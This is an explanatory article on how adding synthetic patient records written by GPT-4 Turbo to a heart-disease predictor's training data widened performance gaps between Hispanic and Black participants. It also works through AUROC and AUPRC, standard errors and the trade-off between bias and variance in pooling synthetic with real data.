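# Group-unaware synthetic data from language models and performance gaps between demographic groups

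## Synthetic training data and performance gaps between groups

Synthetic data are records or texts generated by a model rather than supplied by people. Developers of predictive models use them when they have too little real data. They add generated examples to a real training set, which is usually called augmentation, and train a predictor on the mixture. In recent years the generator has often been a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, which can write plausible patient records when given a handful of real ones. The predictor, called the downstream model, is usually far smaller than the generator, and its mistakes are the ones that affect patients.

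In *Improving Equity in Health Modeling with GPT4-Turbo Generated Synthetic Data* (2024), Smolyak, Welivita and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to generate extra training records for a predictor of heart disease. When the prompt mentioned no racial or ethnic group, the extra records improved the predictor for Hispanic participants but worsened it for Black participants.

### Why developers add synthetic records

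Much of the work on this comes from medicine, where data are hard to get. Smolyak, Bjarnadóttir and colleagues note in *Large language models and synthetic health data* (2024) that health datasets are often small, costly to collect and unrepresentative, and that privacy rules limit sharing. Even a database with hundreds of thousands of patients may hold few from one ethnic group. In *Research from Smith Looks at Progress and Prospects with Large Language Models* (2025), from the Robert H. Smith School of Business, Margrét Bjarnadóttir gives this as the reason for augmenting the data, which is meant to make models work better for poorly represented groups.

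*A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 59 biomedical studies from January 2020 to April 2025 that used language models to generate synthetic data. Of these, 44 relied on prompts, or written instructions to the model. Fifteen studies augmented real data with synthetic data, while 40 trained on synthetic data alone.

Synthetic data can improve a model's performance on groups that are underrepresented in its training data. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), researchers generated ultrasound images of the carotid artery for age ranges that had little data in their dataset, and age prediction improved both for people aged 44 or younger and for people aged 60 or older. Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) are more cautious in *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*. They argue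 that a developer who generates 1,000 patient records from ten Native American people assumes that a diverse population is homogeneous, and that the size of the resulting dataset then invites false confidence. They are discussing other kinds of generator. A language model has also been trained on a great deal of medical text, so it can add information that the ten records do not contain, though that information may not be true of the group.

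### From the prompt to the test

A typical prompt contains context, examples and instructions. Smolyak and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that it was a synthetic data generator and should use its medical knowledge of, for example, hospital admissions. They then showed it 20 real records, with values listed under headings such as age, sex and coronary heart disease. Where necessary, they redrew the sample so that every outcome had at least one positive case. They instructed the model not to copy the examples and to generate new, diverse samples with correct labels.

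The model returned ten records per request, in the same format. Their variety depended partly on temperature, a setting that controls randomness. Below 0.5 the model repeated itself, and above 1.2 it broke the format and produced some obviously unrealistic patients. The researchers mostly used 0.9.

Each generated record has features and an outcome. For example, a record might describe a 58-year-old man with high blood pressure who develops heart disease within ten years. The outcome is the generator's prediction rather than an observation of a real patient, but the downstream model learns from it exactly as it learns from a real diagnosis.

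The developer then pools real and synthetic records and fits the downstream model. In the GPT-4 Turbo study this was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability. Finally, the developer tests the model on real people whose records were not used in the prompt or in training. The test excludes synthetic records because a model could score well on them merely by matching the generator's output. In the mathematical analysis in *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) likewise evaluate a classifier's fairness on the true population, whatever mixture it was trained on.

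### Where group membership enters

The GPT-4 Turbo study used the requests "generate data for 10 patients" and "generate data for 10 Asian patients". For the first, the researchers drew their examples at random from the whole dataset. This is group-unaware generation, which they call "generic". For the second, they drew the examples from Asian patients only. Generation is group-specific if the prompt names a group, if all its examples come from one group, or both.

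The prompt's wording and its examples are therefore separate choices. A prompt that says only "patients" but includes 20 records from Asian patients still gives the generator group information, though a reader might miss it. The study changed both together, so either could explain a difference between its generic and group-specific results.

Group membership can also enter in a third place, the inputs of the downstream model. Smolyak and colleagues gave their logistic regression a group indicator, a variable marking whether a person belongs to the minority group. Their generic condition was therefore group-unaware at generation but group-aware at prediction. Omitting such a variable in the hope of making a model fair is called fairness through unawareness. This is a separate policy from group-unaware generation, and a developer can adopt or reject it whether or not the prompt mentions group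 membership.

### Measuring performance in each group

Most results on this subject are reported as AUROC or AUPRC scores. Both are calculated from a ranking, such as a model's ordering of six people, two of them sick, from highest predicted risk to lowest.

| Ranking, highest risk first | AUROC | AUPRC (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| sick, well, well, sick, well, well | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| well, sick, sick, well, well, well | 0.75 | 0.58 |
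| sick, well, sick, well, well, well | 0.88 | 0.83 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a random sick person above a random well one. Two sick and four well people make eight pairs of one sick and one well person. In the top row, the first sick person outranks all four well people and the second outranks two, so the model ranks six of the eight pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

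AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged people who are sick, and recall is the share of sick people whom the model flags. A common approximation, average precision, is the mean of the precision values at each sick person going down the list. In the top row, these are one out of one and two out of four, for a mean of 0.75. In the middle row, they are one out of two and two out of three, for a mean of 0.58. The two rankings have the same AUROC, but the middle row has a lower AUPRC because a well person is ranked first.

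Swapping one pair of neighbours turns either the top or the middle ranking into the bottom one. AUROC rises by 0.125 in both cases. Average precision rises by 0.08 from the top row and by 0.25 from the middle row, where the mistake is at the head of the list. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that correcting any such mistake raises AUROC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more when the mistake is among high scores.

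Researchers often report AUPRC when the disease is rare because they think it focuses on finding the few positive cases. Smolyak and colleagues report both AUROC and AUPRC partly for this reason. Critics have a strong case against using AUPRC to compare groups. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) points out that AUPRC depends on how common the condition is. Replacing each well person in the top row with two leaves AUROC at 0.75 but lowers average precision to 0.67, although the model orders people no worse. Two groups with different disease rates can therefore have different AUPRCs even if the model ranks both equally well. McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by overall AUPRC can favour the group with the higher disease rate. AUPRC is safer for comparing results for the same group before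 and after augmentation, because the test patients, and therefore the disease rate, stay the same.

AUROC is also limited because it measures only the order of a model's predictions. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian cancer. If all its probabilities were divided by 100, no woman would seem to need advanced surgery, yet the AUROC would stay the same. This also limits how much a group indicator can improve the AUROC within a group. In a logistic regression, the indicator adds the same amount to every member's log-odds, which doesn't change their order. Unless the developer also lets the other weights differ by group, that order depends on weights that the small group shares with the large one.

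### How a gap widens

A performance gap is the difference between two groups' scores on the same measure. The AUROCs below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before augmentation | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Group B loses | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Both gain, A by more | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Group A loses | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

The gap doubles in both the second and third rows, but a group is worse off only in the second. In the last row the gap disappears, but no group has gained. Bjarnadóttir rejects that kind of equality for medicine, saying that on the principle of "do no harm" one would never worsen predictions for some groups to match another. The gap therefore means little without the two groups' scores.

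A performance gap between groups does not prove that a developer did something wrong. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform unequally when the groups differ in their features or disease rates. A change in the gap is easier to interpret. If only the training records change, while the test patients and the type of model stay the same, and chance has been ruled out, the records are the likely cause.

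Unequal performance is also distinct from unequal decision rates. Suppose that 10% of one group and 20% of another have a disease. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1 in both groups and flags people in the second group at twice the rate. It therefore performs equally well in both groups but violates demographic parity, the standard that groups be flagged at equal rates. In medicine, demographic parity suits the allocation of scarce resources, and *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* gives kidney transplants as an example. The concern about group-unaware synthetic data is unequal performance, where a model trained on the data becomes worse at telling sick people from healthy people in one group than in another.

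### Why average-error training favours large groups

Developers normally fit a model by minimizing its average error over all training records. With 900 men and 100 women in the data, that average is 0.9 times the men's error rate plus 0.1 times the women's. Suppose that giving more weight to a symptom more typical of heart attacks in men would prevent 18 mistakes among the men and cause 10 among the women. The total number of mistakes would fall by eight, so training increases the weight. The men's error rate drops by two percentage points, and the women's rises by ten.

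This happens only where the groups differ. If a symptom meant the same thing in women as in men, a model could learn the right weight for both from the men's records. Ma and colleagues state the condition precisely for a classifier that does not see group membership. They assume, among other things, that among patients the classifier narrowly fails to flag, those from the smaller group are more likely to be sick than those from the larger group with the same features. The gap in true positive rates (the share of sick people the model catches) is then at least a constant times α − ½, where α is the larger group's share of the data. This minimum gap grows as α increases, even if neither group changes.

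Experiments in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) support this. With training to minimize average error, the largest group came close to its best achievable loss, while the rare groups performed poorly. Training a separate model for each group worked better in every setting.

Counting each woman nine times corrects the weights but leaves only 100 women to learn from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a performance gap into differences in bias, variance and noise. Bias is error that arises because the type of model cannot fit a group's pattern. Variance is error that depends on which people happened to be in the training set, and it tends to be larger for small groups. Noise is the error that even an ideal predictor would make with the same features. More records from the small group can reduce variance,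 but reducing noise requires measuring something new about each patient.

Synthetic records look attractive because they promise to correct the weights and supply more examples at once. Adding 800 synthetic records of women would make the two groups equal in size. Eight-ninths of the women's weight in training would then come from synthetic records, so it would depend on their fidelity, meaning how closely they match real women.

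## The GPT-4 Turbo experiment on heart disease and hospital data

In their review of synthetic health data, Smolyak and colleagues proposed that researchers compare language-model records with existing machine-learning methods for helping small groups. Smolyak, Welivita and colleagues (2024) then tested whether records from GPT-4 Turbo help a predictor more than those methods do, and whether naming the group in the prompt matters. The generated records beat the existing methods in most experiments, and naming the group added little or nothing. The results for individual groups are more mixed, and some are based on very few people.

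### Two datasets, one minority group at a time

The heart disease data come from the Framingham Heart Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948. Smolyak and colleagues used two of its cohorts, Offspring and Omni 1. The Offspring cohort consists mostly of the original participants' children and the children's spouses. The study added the much smaller Omni 1 cohort in the 1990s to include residents from minority backgrounds.

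The researchers predicted three outcomes. Coronary heart disease (CHD) is disease of the arteries that supply the heart. In congestive heart failure (CHF), the heart pumps too weakly to meet the body's needs. Cardiovascular disease (CVD) is a broad category that includes both, as well as other conditions such as stroke.

The other dataset was MIMIC-IV, a research database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Framingham has few minority participants, whereas MIMIC-IV has thousands of Black patients. A shortage of Black patients in the MIMIC-IV training set is therefore artificial, and the dataset has many more people left for testing.

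For each experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 White records and 100 records from one minority group. If one person in ten had the disease, the downstream model would learn from about ten sick people in the minority group. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, tested it on people outside the training set, repeated the procedure 25 times and averaged the scores.

In separate experiments, one model learned from White and Hispanic records and another from White and Black records. No model learned from all three groups, which limits what a comparison between the Hispanic and Black results can show.

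### The methods GPT-4 Turbo had to beat

Smolyak and colleagues compared the generated records with the unaugmented data and three standard remedies. The simplest remedy was upweighting, which makes each minority record count for more during training, although the model still learns from the same 100 people.

They also trained a separate model for the minority group. Such a model can fit that group's own pattern without interference from the White majority's data, but it can't learn from the 1,000 White records. Those records would be useful if age raises the risk of heart disease in much the same way in both groups.

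The last remedy was SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique), which is much older than large language models. It takes a real record, finds a similar one, and creates a new record somewhere between them, using only the data in those two. For example, it might create a 55-year-old with a cholesterol level of 220 from a 50-year-old with a level of 200 and a 60-year-old with a level of 240.

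GPT-4 Turbo can also draw on the medical text in its training data, which may explain the result if its synthetic records help where SMOTE and upweighting do not. But additional rows can also make a model more stable even if they contain no new information. Adding copies of randomly chosen real records would help test whether the extra rows alone explain the improvement.

Each group-specific prompt contained 20 of the 100 minority training records. If the researchers drew the generic prompt's examples from all 1,100 training records, a prompt would have contained on average about 18 records from White people and two from the minority group, and about one prompt in seven would have contained no minority records.

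The paper does not clearly state how many generated records went into each training set. That number determines how much of the downstream model's behaviour comes from GPT-4 Turbo. A hundred generated records would have supplemented the real minority records, while 900 would have far outnumbered them.

### Gains for Hispanic participants, losses for Black participants

The table gives the average AUROC on Framingham for the unaugmented data and for the two kinds of prompt.

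| Group | Outcome | Baseline | Generic prompt | Group prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | CHD | 0.6778 | 0.7899 | 0.7903 |
| Hispanic | CVD | 0.6874 | 0.7382 | 0.7312 |
| Hispanic | CHF | 0.8144 | 0.8831 | 0.8685 |
| Black | CHD | 0.6028 | 0.5869 | 0.5791 |
| Black | CVD | 0.6796 | 0.6434 | 0.6172 |
| Black | CHF | 0.6531 | 0.6389 | 0.6163 |

Augmentation raised every AUROC score for Hispanic participants and lowered every one for Black participants. For Hispanic participants, the choice of prompt made almost no difference on CHD, and the generic prompt did slightly better on CVD and CHF. For Black participants, the group prompt lowered AUROC by 0.024, 0.062 and 0.037 on CHD, CVD and CHF, compared with 0.016, 0.036 and 0.014 for the generic prompt.

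The gains for Hispanic people are large, given that augmentation added no new patients. On CHD, the baseline model ranked a random sick Hispanic person above a random well one 68% of the time, and augmentation raised this to 79%. The CHD score for Black people started out poor and ended at 58 or 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

On MIMIC-IV, the changes were mostly small. A developer who saw only those results would probably conclude that neither augmentation nor prompt wording matters much.

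Augmentation helps some datasets much more than others. *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples* (2025) describes a simulation on 13 large health datasets, using statistical generators and a more flexible type of downstream model. Augmentation helped most when there were few observations, the baseline AUROC was low, the outcome was fairly balanced between sick and well, and some variables had many categories. Such differences could explain why Framingham responded more strongly than MIMIC-IV, but they don't explain the contrast within Framingham. Black participants had a lower baseline than Hispanic participants on all three outcomes, so they should have gained more, but their performance fell.

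### Checking the paper's own reading

Smolyak and colleagues describe the improvement for Hispanic participants as at least 8%. This is a relative change, the gain in AUROC divided by the starting AUROC. Under the generic prompt, the improvement is 16.5% for CHD and 8.4% for CHF, but only 7.4% for CVD. Under the group prompt, it exceeds 8% only for CHD and is 6.4% and 6.6% for the other two outcomes.

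The shortfall is small, but percentage gains in AUROC are hard to interpret anyway, because random guessing already scores 0.5. On CHD, the margin over guessing rose 63%, from 0.178 to 0.290. Absolute gains in AUROC avoid this problem. Under the generic prompt, they were 0.112 for CHD, 0.051 for CVD and 0.069 for CHF.

An earlier summary of the work, Smolyak's November 2024 conference poster *LLM-Based Synthetic Tabular Data Generation for Health Equity*, was more favourable than the paper. Smolyak reported that group-specific records can improve performance for smaller groups, even compared with reweighting and other kinds of augmentation. This is true of the Hispanic results, but the poster's abstract does not mention that performance might get worse for a group or that a generic prompt might do as well.

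The difference between the Hispanic and Black scores grew under both prompts.

| Hispanic AUROC minus Black AUROC | Baseline | Generic prompt | Group prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHD | 0.075 | 0.203 | 0.211 |
| CVD | 0.008 | 0.095 | 0.114 |
| CHF | 0.161 | 0.244 | 0.252 |

On CVD, the gap between the two groups grew from almost zero to about a tenth of a point. The group prompt widened the gap more than the generic prompt did on every outcome, so these results don't support the idea that naming the group would have protected Black participants.

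Under the generic prompt, the Hispanic gains account for 88% of the widening of the gap on CHD, 83% on CHF and 58% on CVD, and the Black losses account for the rest. If the Black scores had held steady, the gap would still have grown considerably, but there would have been much less cause for concern.

The Hispanic and Black scores also come from two different predictors, the first trained on White and Hispanic records and the second on White and Black records. Smolyak and colleagues therefore showed that the same procedure had opposite results when they applied it to the two groups separately, not that one predictor got better for one group while getting worse for the other.

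A hospital would more likely train one predictor for all its patients. Synthetic Hispanic records would then also affect predictions for Black patients, because the model would use most of the same weights for both groups. The harm to Black patients could be larger or smaller than in the experiment, and the Framingham results don't show which.

### AUPRC favours the group prompt

For Black participants, the group prompt scored higher than the generic prompt on AUPRC but lower on AUROC for all three outcomes.

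Both results can be correct, because AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking. The group prompt would produce this pattern if it moved a few sick people to the top and moved others down among the healthy.

When few people are sick, a small change in ranking can noticeably change average precision. Suppose 7 of 70 people are sick, and the highest-ranked of them moves from second place to first. Average precision rises by 0.071, but AUROC rises by only 0.002 because the sick person has overtaken just one of 63 healthy people.

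Which score matters more depends on how a clinic would use the predictor. If it can offer extra tests to only five people, the top of the list matters most, and the group prompt may be the better choice. If it wants to catch most of the people who will develop heart disease, it has to set the cut-off further down the list, where the AUROC result suggests the group prompt did worse. A few people could reverse either result, so neither is a strong reason to prefer one prompt.

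### How few people the test included

After the researchers took 100 people from each group in the Framingham data for training, too few minority participants remained for precise testing.

| Group | Participants | Taken for training | Left for testing, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 215 | 100 | 115 |
| Black | 170 | 100 | 70 |
| Asian | 111 | 100 | 11 |

Eleven people are too few for a usable AUROC. If only one of them were sick, the AUROC would be the share of the ten healthy people ranked below that person, so it could only be a multiple of 0.1.

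The paper gives no standard errors or confidence intervals, but a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982 allows a rough estimate. Write A for the AUROC, m for the number of sick people in the test and n for the number of healthy people. The standard error (SE), which indicates how much the score would typically vary from one sample of people to another, is then given by

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

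Here Q₁ = A / (2 − A) approximates the probability that two random sick people both outrank the same healthy person. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the probability that one sick person outranks two random healthy people. Both terms are necessary because the same person appears in many pairs, so one sick person with an unusually low predicted risk puts dozens of pairs in the wrong order.

If the AUROC is 0.60, close to the Black baseline for CHD, and 7 of the 70 people tested are sick and 63 are healthy, then Q₁ is 0.429 and Q₂ is 0.450. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.24, 0.41 and 5.58, which sum to 6.23. Dividing by the 441 pairs gives 0.0141, and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.12. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.02.

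A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, so in this example it would run from 0.37 to 0.83. A test of this size could therefore hardly distinguish a useless model from a good one. With twice as many sick people among the 70, the standard error would still be 0.09.

The reported changes for Black participants are much smaller than this. In the same example, the generic prompt's loss of 0.016 on CHD amounts to seven of the 441 pairs, which would happen if one sick person dropped below seven healthy people in the ranking.

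The same difficulty arises in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026), where Hispanic and Latino patients have the lowest AUROC of any ethnic group, at 0.82. The confidence interval is 0.15 wide and includes the score of every other ethnic group, so the researchers decline to conclude that the model performs differently for these patients. The interval in the Framingham example is about three times as wide.

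### Paired comparisons and repeated splits

The standard error of 0.12 applies to one model's score. It overstates the uncertainty about a change in score, because the baseline and augmented models are tested on the same participants. If the sample happens to include several sick people with no obvious risk factors, both models will do badly on them, and much of that effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

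How much cancels depends on the correlation between the two scores, meaning how closely they would rise and fall together across samples of people. If both have a standard error of 0.12, the standard error of the change is as follows.

| Correlation between the two scores | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 |

Two logistic regressions that share 1,100 real training records may well rank people similarly, so a high correlation is plausible. Calculating it would require each participant's predicted risk under both models, and the published results are averages. Even if the correlation were 0.99, the generic prompt's losses of 0.016 on CHD and 0.014 on CHF would be within one standard error.

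If the researchers split the data afresh for each of the 25 repeats, nearly all 170 Black participants would appear in the test set at some point, each about ten times. Averaging over the splits would then remove much of the chance variation from who is assigned to training and who to testing, but not from which 170 people joined the study. The repeats reuse the same people, so 25 test sets with 70 Black participants each provide less information than 1,750 different participants would.

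At best, averaging would make the results about as precise as a test on all 170 people. If 17 of them had the disease, an AUROC of 0.60 would have a standard error of 0.08. With a correlation of 0.95 between the models, the standard error of a change would be about 0.024. The generic prompt's losses on CHD and CHF are smaller than one standard error, and its loss on CVD is 1.5 standard errors. Only the group prompt's loss of 0.062 on CVD, about 2.5 standard errors, would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

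The Hispanic gain on CHD is less likely to be chance. A test on all 215 Hispanic participants, with about one in ten sick, would give standard errors of 0.07 for the baseline score and 0.06 for the augmented one. Even if the correlation between the two scores were only 0.7, the standard error of the change would be about 0.05, less than half the gain of 0.112. These calculations are rough, because the true number of sick people differs by outcome and the formula treats each model as fixed. But they suggest that augmentation probably helped Hispanic participants on CHD, while the harm to Black participants under the generic prompt may be partly or wholly chance.

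The Black scores fell in all six comparisons. That would happen once in 64 times if each comparison were an independent coin toss, but it is probably more likely here because the comparisons are far from independent. Both prompts are compared with the same baseline on the same people, and the outcomes overlap, because everyone who develops CHD or CHF also counts as having CVD. If the unaugmented model happened to do well on the available Black participants, that alone could make several of the changes look like losses.

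### Looking for a repeat with newer models

GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and is several generations old. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026 and reported AUROC by group. The closest is Smolyak's doctoral dissertation, *Identifying and Mitigating Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, which extended the method to three language models and two prompt templates on two health datasets. The University of Maryland restricts access to the full text, and the public abstract gives no results by group.

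In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) used a prompt adapted from the same template with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. They gave the model 200 records from MIMIC-IV and told it to treat race as a sensitive attribute. Black patients made up 18% of the real data and 49% of the generated data, so the two racial groups in the study were nearly balanced in the generated data.

Nagesh and colleagues trained a predictor of long hospital stays on synthetic records alone, whereas Smolyak and colleagues had added synthetic records to real ones. On real patients, its AUROC was 0.64, compared with 0.85 for a predictor trained on real data. Nagesh and colleagues measured fairness by how much a prediction changes when a patient's recorded race is switched, and by whether the model flags Black and White patients at equal rates. The synthetic data improved both measures. However, a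 predictor that assigned everyone the same risk would score perfectly on both, so the improvement does not show whether the model became better or worse at identifying sick Black patients.

Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025), in *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, also worked with MIMIC-IV. They trained a language model on the hospital records, labelled by group and outcome, instead of prompting a general-purpose chatbot. They generated patients with this model until every combination of group and outcome was equally common, then trained five types of model on the enlarged dataset to predict deaths in hospital.

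Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision and recall at a particular cut-off. It rose on average in every racial group, while AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, held steady. Adding synthetic patients who die tends to raise predicted risks overall. More patients then cross the cut-off, and the F1 score can rise even if the ranking is no better than before. On AUROC, which both studies report, their findings agree with the mostly small changes that Smolyak and colleagues saw on MIMIC-IV.

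In the most recent related experiment, reported in *SynthCraft*, Callender, Boyd and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to guide a researcher through the work and run established statistical generators, but not to write patient records. They applied the system to 2,924 people in a US national health survey and added synthetic records until the ethnic groups were equal in size. The task was to predict whether a person had reported a heart attack.

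Augmentation with any of the four generators lowered AUROC overall and within subgroups. Callender and colleagues were not surprised, since the model trained on real data already had an AUROC of 0.82 and performed consistently across subgroups. Their result shows that having equal numbers of records for each group does not guarantee better predictions, even when each group gets its own synthetic records. It does not show how well GPT-5 would do if it wrote the records.

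Most researchers probably can no longer repeat the experiment exactly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* list gave October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 Turbo, and OpenAI had already shut down the preview versions in March. GPT-4 Turbo is absent from a later list of models awaiting shutdown, in which OpenAI directs users of several older models to the GPT-6 series. A new study would therefore have to use a different generator. If its results differed from those of 2024, the cause might be the newer model or chance, since the test included only 70 Black participants.

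## How the same synthetic records can help one group and harm another

On the Framingham data, augmentation raised scores for Hispanic participants and lowered them for Black participants, though chance may explain much of the drop. A real split would not be surprising. Adding synthetic records makes an estimate steadier, but also biases it towards the way the generator depicts patients. Whether a group gains depends on which effect is larger, and that can easily differ between two groups that receive identical records.

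### The simplest case: estimating an average

Suppose a researcher estimates a group's average blood pressure by measuring n randomly chosen members. If individual readings have variance σ², the sample average has an expected squared error of σ²/n.

The researcher then adds m synthetic readings with the same variance, but with a mean that is off by δ, and averages everything together. The synthetic readings make up a share m/(n+m) of the data, so they shift the result by that share of δ. In return, the result varies less, because it now rests on n+m readings. The expected squared error becomes

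(m/(n+m))² δ² + σ²/(n+m)

The first term is the squared systematic error and the second is the variance. Adding the synthetic readings reduced the variance by σ²/n − σ²/(n+m), which equals σ²m/(n(n+m)). They help if the systematic term is smaller than that saving. Multiplying both sides by (n+m)²/m² gives the condition

δ² < σ² (1/n + 1/m)

In *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024) give the same error formula for several averages estimated at once. They criticise simple pooling because, as m grows, its error approaches δ², the error the researcher would get by discarding the real data.

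Suppose a language model, given a prompt that names no group, writes 1,000 blood pressure readings that average 130. The true average is 129 in Group A and 126 in Group B, the standard deviation is 20 points, and the researcher has 100 real readings from each group. Measured in standard deviations, σ is 1 and δ is 0.05 for Group A and 0.20 for Group B. The threshold is the square root of 1/100 + 1/1,000, or about 0.105.

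| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Squared error, 100 real readings | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Squared error with 1,000 synthetic readings added | 0.0030 | 0.0340 |
| Typical error in points, before and after | 2.0, then 1.1 | 2.0, then 3.7 |
| Real readings that would give the same final error | 336 | 29 |

Adding the same synthetic readings helps Group A as much as adding data from 236 more real people, but harms Group B as much as discarding the data from 71 of the 100 real people.

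### How the amount of data changes the answer

More real data lowers the threshold. With 1,000 real readings from Group A instead of 100, the threshold falls to about 0.045, and adding the synthetic readings raises the squared error slightly, from 0.0010 to 0.0011. The same synthetic records can therefore help one group and harm another with the same δ if the second group has many more real records. This difference can't explain the Framingham results, because Smolyak and colleagues trained on 100 real records from each minority group.

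The number of synthetic readings matters too. For Group B, adding 14 of them lowers the squared error by about 6%, adding more than 33 raises it, and adding 1,000 makes it more than three times as large. For Group A, every additional reading lowers the error, although it never falls below 0.0025. *Beyond Real Data* (2025) derives a rule for prediction models in general: the best ratio of synthetic to real data is unlimited if the mismatch between the two is smaller than the variance from real data alone, and zero otherwise. The rule roughly agrees with this example, but it misses small gains like the one from 14 readings because it comes from an upper bound on the error rather than the error itself.

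Collecting more real data does not solve the problem if the developer keeps adding synthetic data in proportion. With 10,000 real and 100,000 synthetic readings, Group B's squared error would still be 0.033, about 330 times the error from the real readings alone. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) proves that this error floor also exists for linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights a little after each record. The floor is proportional to the squared synthetic share times the squared mismatch.

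Li and Zou also prove that the floor disappears if the developer trains on the synthetic records first and the real ones afterwards. The synthetic records then determine only where the second stage starts, and training on the real records gradually corrects that starting point. The correction grows with the number of real records, so a group with 100 real records would keep more of the synthetic error than a group with 10,000. In Li and Zou's one-variable example, training on synthetic records first helps only if it leaves the model closer to the truth than its original starting point.

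### What the inequality assumes

The calculation assumes that the real readings are a random sample of the group and that the synthetic readings are independent of each other and of the real ones. Records from a language model are probably not independent in either way. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its patients ten at a time from a shared set of examples, so patients from the same request may resemble each other, and 1,000 synthetic patients may make an estimate no more stable than a few hundred independent ones would. The examples were also real training records, so if the 100 real people happened to have unusually high blood pressure, the synthetic people may have it too.

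In the extreme case, a generator that only reproduced the sample's average would add nothing, no matter how many records it produced. In *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) call augmentation from the developer's own dataset "bootstrapped". They cite studies in which it did about as well as simple methods such as SMOTE and random oversampling, or at most modestly better. They argue that the generator must bring in relevant information from elsewhere to improve predictions for a population that the dataset covers poorly. A language model's training text could supply that information, but it could also be the source of δ.

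The formula also gives every record the same weight. A developer who knew δ could reduce the error by weighting real and synthetic records differently. In the example, simple pooling gives the synthetic average 91% of the weight in both groups, but the best weight is 74% for Group A and 20% for Group B. At 20%, Group B's squared error falls to 0.0080, below the 0.0100 from real data alone. Jain and colleagues point out that the ideal weighting is always better than ignoring the extra data, even when the mismatch is large.

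*Data enriched linear regression* (Chen, Owen and Shi, 2013) shows that a biased second dataset of any size is worth at most σ²/δ² additional real observations. That limit is 400 people for Group A and 25 for Group B.

The developer doesn't know δ. The obvious estimate is the difference between the synthetic and real averages, but its standard error is the square root of σ²(1/n + 1/m), which is also the threshold between help and harm. With 100 real readings, a conventional significance test would fail to detect Group B's mismatch about half the time. Chen, Owen and Shi compared several ways of deciding how far to trust the larger dataset, using simulations with 100 good observations and 1,000 biased ones. Of the methods that used the data to decide, pooling unless a test found a difference had the largest worst-case error.

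Kulynych and colleagues describe the same difficulty as a circular dependency. Developers use augmentation because they have little data from a population, but that shortage may also leave them unable to check whether it worked. Kulynych and colleagues suggest that a few hundred representative records may be enough for testing when training would need thousands. By comparison, Framingham had at most 70 Black participants left for testing.

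### From an average to a ranking

A disease predictor has a weight for each feature, and each weight can be off by a different amount. Only some of these errors affect AUROC. In the invented example below, the correct score is blood pressure plus twice blood sugar, both measured in points above a healthy level.

| Person | Blood pressure | Blood sugar | Outcome | Correct score | Score lowered by 2 | Score with weights swapped |
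|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | sick | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | sick | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | well | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | well | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | well | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| AUROC | | | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Lowering everyone's score by 2 leaves the order unchanged, as would doubling both weights. Swapping the weights moves the third person, who is well but has high blood pressure, above both sick people. AUROC therefore depends on the size of the weights relative to each other.

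Suppose a generator overstates the log-odds of heart disease by the same amount for every patient in one group. A predictor that learns only this error would overestimate the group's risk, which could lead to unnecessary treatment, but its AUROC for the group would not change. A generator that exaggerates the role of blood pressure and understates that of blood sugar can lower the AUROC. The Framingham scores could therefore reveal the second kind of error but not the first.

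### How one group's records affect another group's predictions

With two features, a logistic regression with a group indicator has the form

log-odds of disease = b₀ + b₁ × blood pressure + b₂ × blood sugar + c × group

Because all patients share b₁ and b₂, records from one group can change the ranking in every group.

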